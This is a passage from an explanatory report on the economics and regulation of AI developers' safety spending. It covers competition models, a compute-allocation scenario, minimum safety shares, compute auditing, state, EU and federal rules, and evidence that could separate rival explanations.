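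Competition can widen this difference, and more money doesn't always narrow it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety, while with many firms they can make the race more dangerous. A tax on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Credible commitments also help in the model, because if one firm convincingly slows down, its rivals do too, but outsiders must be able to check that it has slowed down.

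### Who should give up the computing power?

Gan asks whether extra computing for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the computers that become available when the research is finished.

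Gan's scenario has one developer instead of three, but the same 18-month timetable and 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed as the three-developer race. A regulator minimises the risk, but can reduce the value customers receive from AI services over the 18 months by at most 11.5%. It can delay each capability by at most 12 months, since a rival could catch up during a longer delay.

| Rule | Capabilities research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
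|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, at a constant rate | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Capabilities research pays, at a constant rate | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

Customers lose the same amount under each of the last three rules. The last one assumes that customers couldn't use the computers freed when capabilities research ends, so they lose little if it ends later. If they could use more than about 63.5% of all computing at that point, they would lose more from the delay than if the computing for safety were taken from them at the start.

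The computing for extra safety work should also come from capabilities research if that research uses more than about 64% of the total to begin with, because losing one percentage point slows a large programme less than a small one. Anthropic may be above that threshold. Gan calculates from its accounts that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users, the company's internal use and some safety work, so capabilities research's share could be below 64%.

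Early safety spending works better because what researchers learn reduces every later danger. Under the third rule, the safety share is higher for about the first 12 months. A careful regulator might therefore want the safety share to fall over time, provided that it starts high. In other economic models, a society should instead devote more to safety as it gets richer, because it values extra consumption less. Gan's result depends on valuing services equally at every date, and on the danger ending once AI surpasses the experts. If the danger continued, the chance of catastrophe under the second rule would be 99%.

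The model's safety shares also have a different base from Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of research computing. As a share of research computing, Gan's starting figure is 9%, the constant rule raises it to 23%, and the early rule begins at 34%. A fall from 6% to 4% at Anthropic would therefore not resemble the path Gan recommends.

The percentages depend on how productive safety research is. Gan fitted this to a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a more cautious regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause. The model also has strongly diminishing returns, so nearly tripling the safety share speeds up learning by only about 36%. The choice of who should pay is less sensitive to the assumed danger, and the 63.5% threshold stays the same if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%.

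### Minimum shares and audits

Setting a fixed share for safety avoids the need to estimate the best amount. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan also describes an AI Futures Project proposal that would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for openly published safety research, and set a monthly limit on risk.

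Raising the safety share to a third would be a drastic change. If Anthropic's research computing quadrupled in a year and its safety share had to rise from 6% to 33%, safety computing would need to grow about 22-fold. A company could hardly find useful work for that much computing so quickly. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since Bengio and colleagues' category is broader than Anthropic's and refers to budgets rather than computing. Even so, a rule phased in gradually would waste less money on work done mainly to use up computing.

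A minimum share has a clear advantage over voluntary spending because rivals have to meet it too. But it measures what a developer puts in, not how much safer its systems become. American hospitals that bought security technology for show got little protection from it, and a developer could likewise fill its quota with cheap experiments that never change a model.

Any such rule also needs someone to measure the share. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their computers, including who started it, how long it ran and which code and data it used. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the result.

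This could detect a large reallocation. In Larsen and Dean's example, slowing down means cutting capabilities research from about two thirds of all computing to 20%. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, auditors could confirm the cut, but they couldn't tell whether a safety share had risen from 6% to 8%. A minimum share for safety therefore needs more precise auditing than a limit on capabilities research, unless the minimum is far above current spending.

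### What the law requires

Existing law regulates what AI developers disclose more than what they spend on safety. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, several recent state laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, require companies to describe their safety practices and publish the descriptions. Neither sets a minimum safety budget. A developer can follow its published framework while the share of its spending that goes to safety falls, unless the framework promises a particular share.

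The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating spending. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks enough staff, money and computing power for the level of risk. The code doesn't say how much is enough. This lets developers spend less if methods become cheaper, but it also makes a shortfall hard to prove.

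Larsen and Dean want developers to include their computing figures in the frameworks that SB 53 requires, because the law penalises false statements. They see this as a starting point, but would prefer financial disclosures, which carry greater liability. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spends on computing in 15 minutes, though bad publicity could cost a developer far more.

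Federal policy adds little so far. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House accord of September 2026 as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Gan notes that the accord reserves no computing power for safety research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June that isn't law, has a section on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

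Anthropic supported the state laws but now argues that transparency alone is not enough. As long as the law lets developers decide how much to spend on safety, the forecasts above depend mainly on developers' incentives.

### Why developers may not behave like deployers

Most of the evidence on the five explanations comes from companies that use AI or buy computer security. Frontier developers differ from these companies in ways that weaken some explanations more than others.

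A pattern that describes most companies can fail to hold for all the leading AI developers. There are only three or four of them, so one resignation or lawsuit can change the average, whereas unusual decisions tend to cancel out in a survey of 500 deployers. The people who control the leading developers may also want something other than profit.

Developers also know far more about AI than deployers do. A wholesaler may not know how to test an agent with fake invoices, but a frontier developer employs people who invent such tests. A shortage of trained staff is therefore a weaker explanation for developers. A shortage of methods may be a stronger one, because developers have to control systems that nobody has built before and can't rely on a supplier, while deployers can often buy or copy an existing safeguard.

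Leading developers can't easily claim to be unaware of the danger, since several of their executives have publicly warned of catastrophe. But they may still misjudge its size or their own ability to control it. In the interview with Gilson, Jones described how a developer may reason that it is perhaps more careful than its rivals and should therefore keep racing, though at most one developer can be right about being the most careful.

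The explanations based on externalities and competition carry over best, because neither requires firms to be ignorant of the risks. A developer may understand what an accident would do to the public and still bear only part of the loss. Yet *Cooperating against Catastrophe* points out that companies find it easier to slow down together if they give any weight to losses outside the firm. Developers whose leaders care about those losses may therefore spend more on safety than the evidence from deployers suggests.

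Even for these two explanations, the numbers don't apply to a fast-growing AI developer. The elasticity of about 0.7 between revenue and security spending came from comparing companies of different sizes in one year. A developer whose computing power quadruples in a year is in a very different situation from a company that is four times as large as another.

### Observations that would decide between the forecasts

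The most useful evidence would be two measurements of one developer's safety share, made the same way a year apart. If research computing quadrupled and the share fell from 6% to 5%, safety computing would have grown 3.3-fold, an elasticity of 0.87. But small errors matter. If the true share stayed at 6%, but the first measurement was one percentage point too high and the second one point too low, the elasticity would appear to be 0.76 instead of 1. Averages over several months would be much more reliable than measurements from single weeks.

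Other observations would help to show why the share had changed:

- Losses that fall on others: a new liability rule should raise spending most at the developers it covers.
- Unseen risk: a serious incident at one developer should raise spending at others with similar systems.
- Missing skills: safety teams should leave some of their computing power unused, as well as having jobs they can't fill. If teams keep asking for more and managers refuse, the company has a different priority.
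- Unclear ownership: spending on a neglected task should rise once one person is in charge of it, without an incident or a new rule.
- Competition: the share should fall when a rival catches up, and recover when a limit that outsiders can verify binds both companies.
- Demand from customers: developers should spend more on preventing failures that customers can measure, while spending on other dangers grows more slowly.

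Several of these changes may happen in the same month, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Developers could make them easier to separate by publishing separate figures for safety research, monitoring and reliability work, along with the date of each major policy change. If an incident then affected only one developer, or a law covered only some of them, researchers could use the others as a comparison group.
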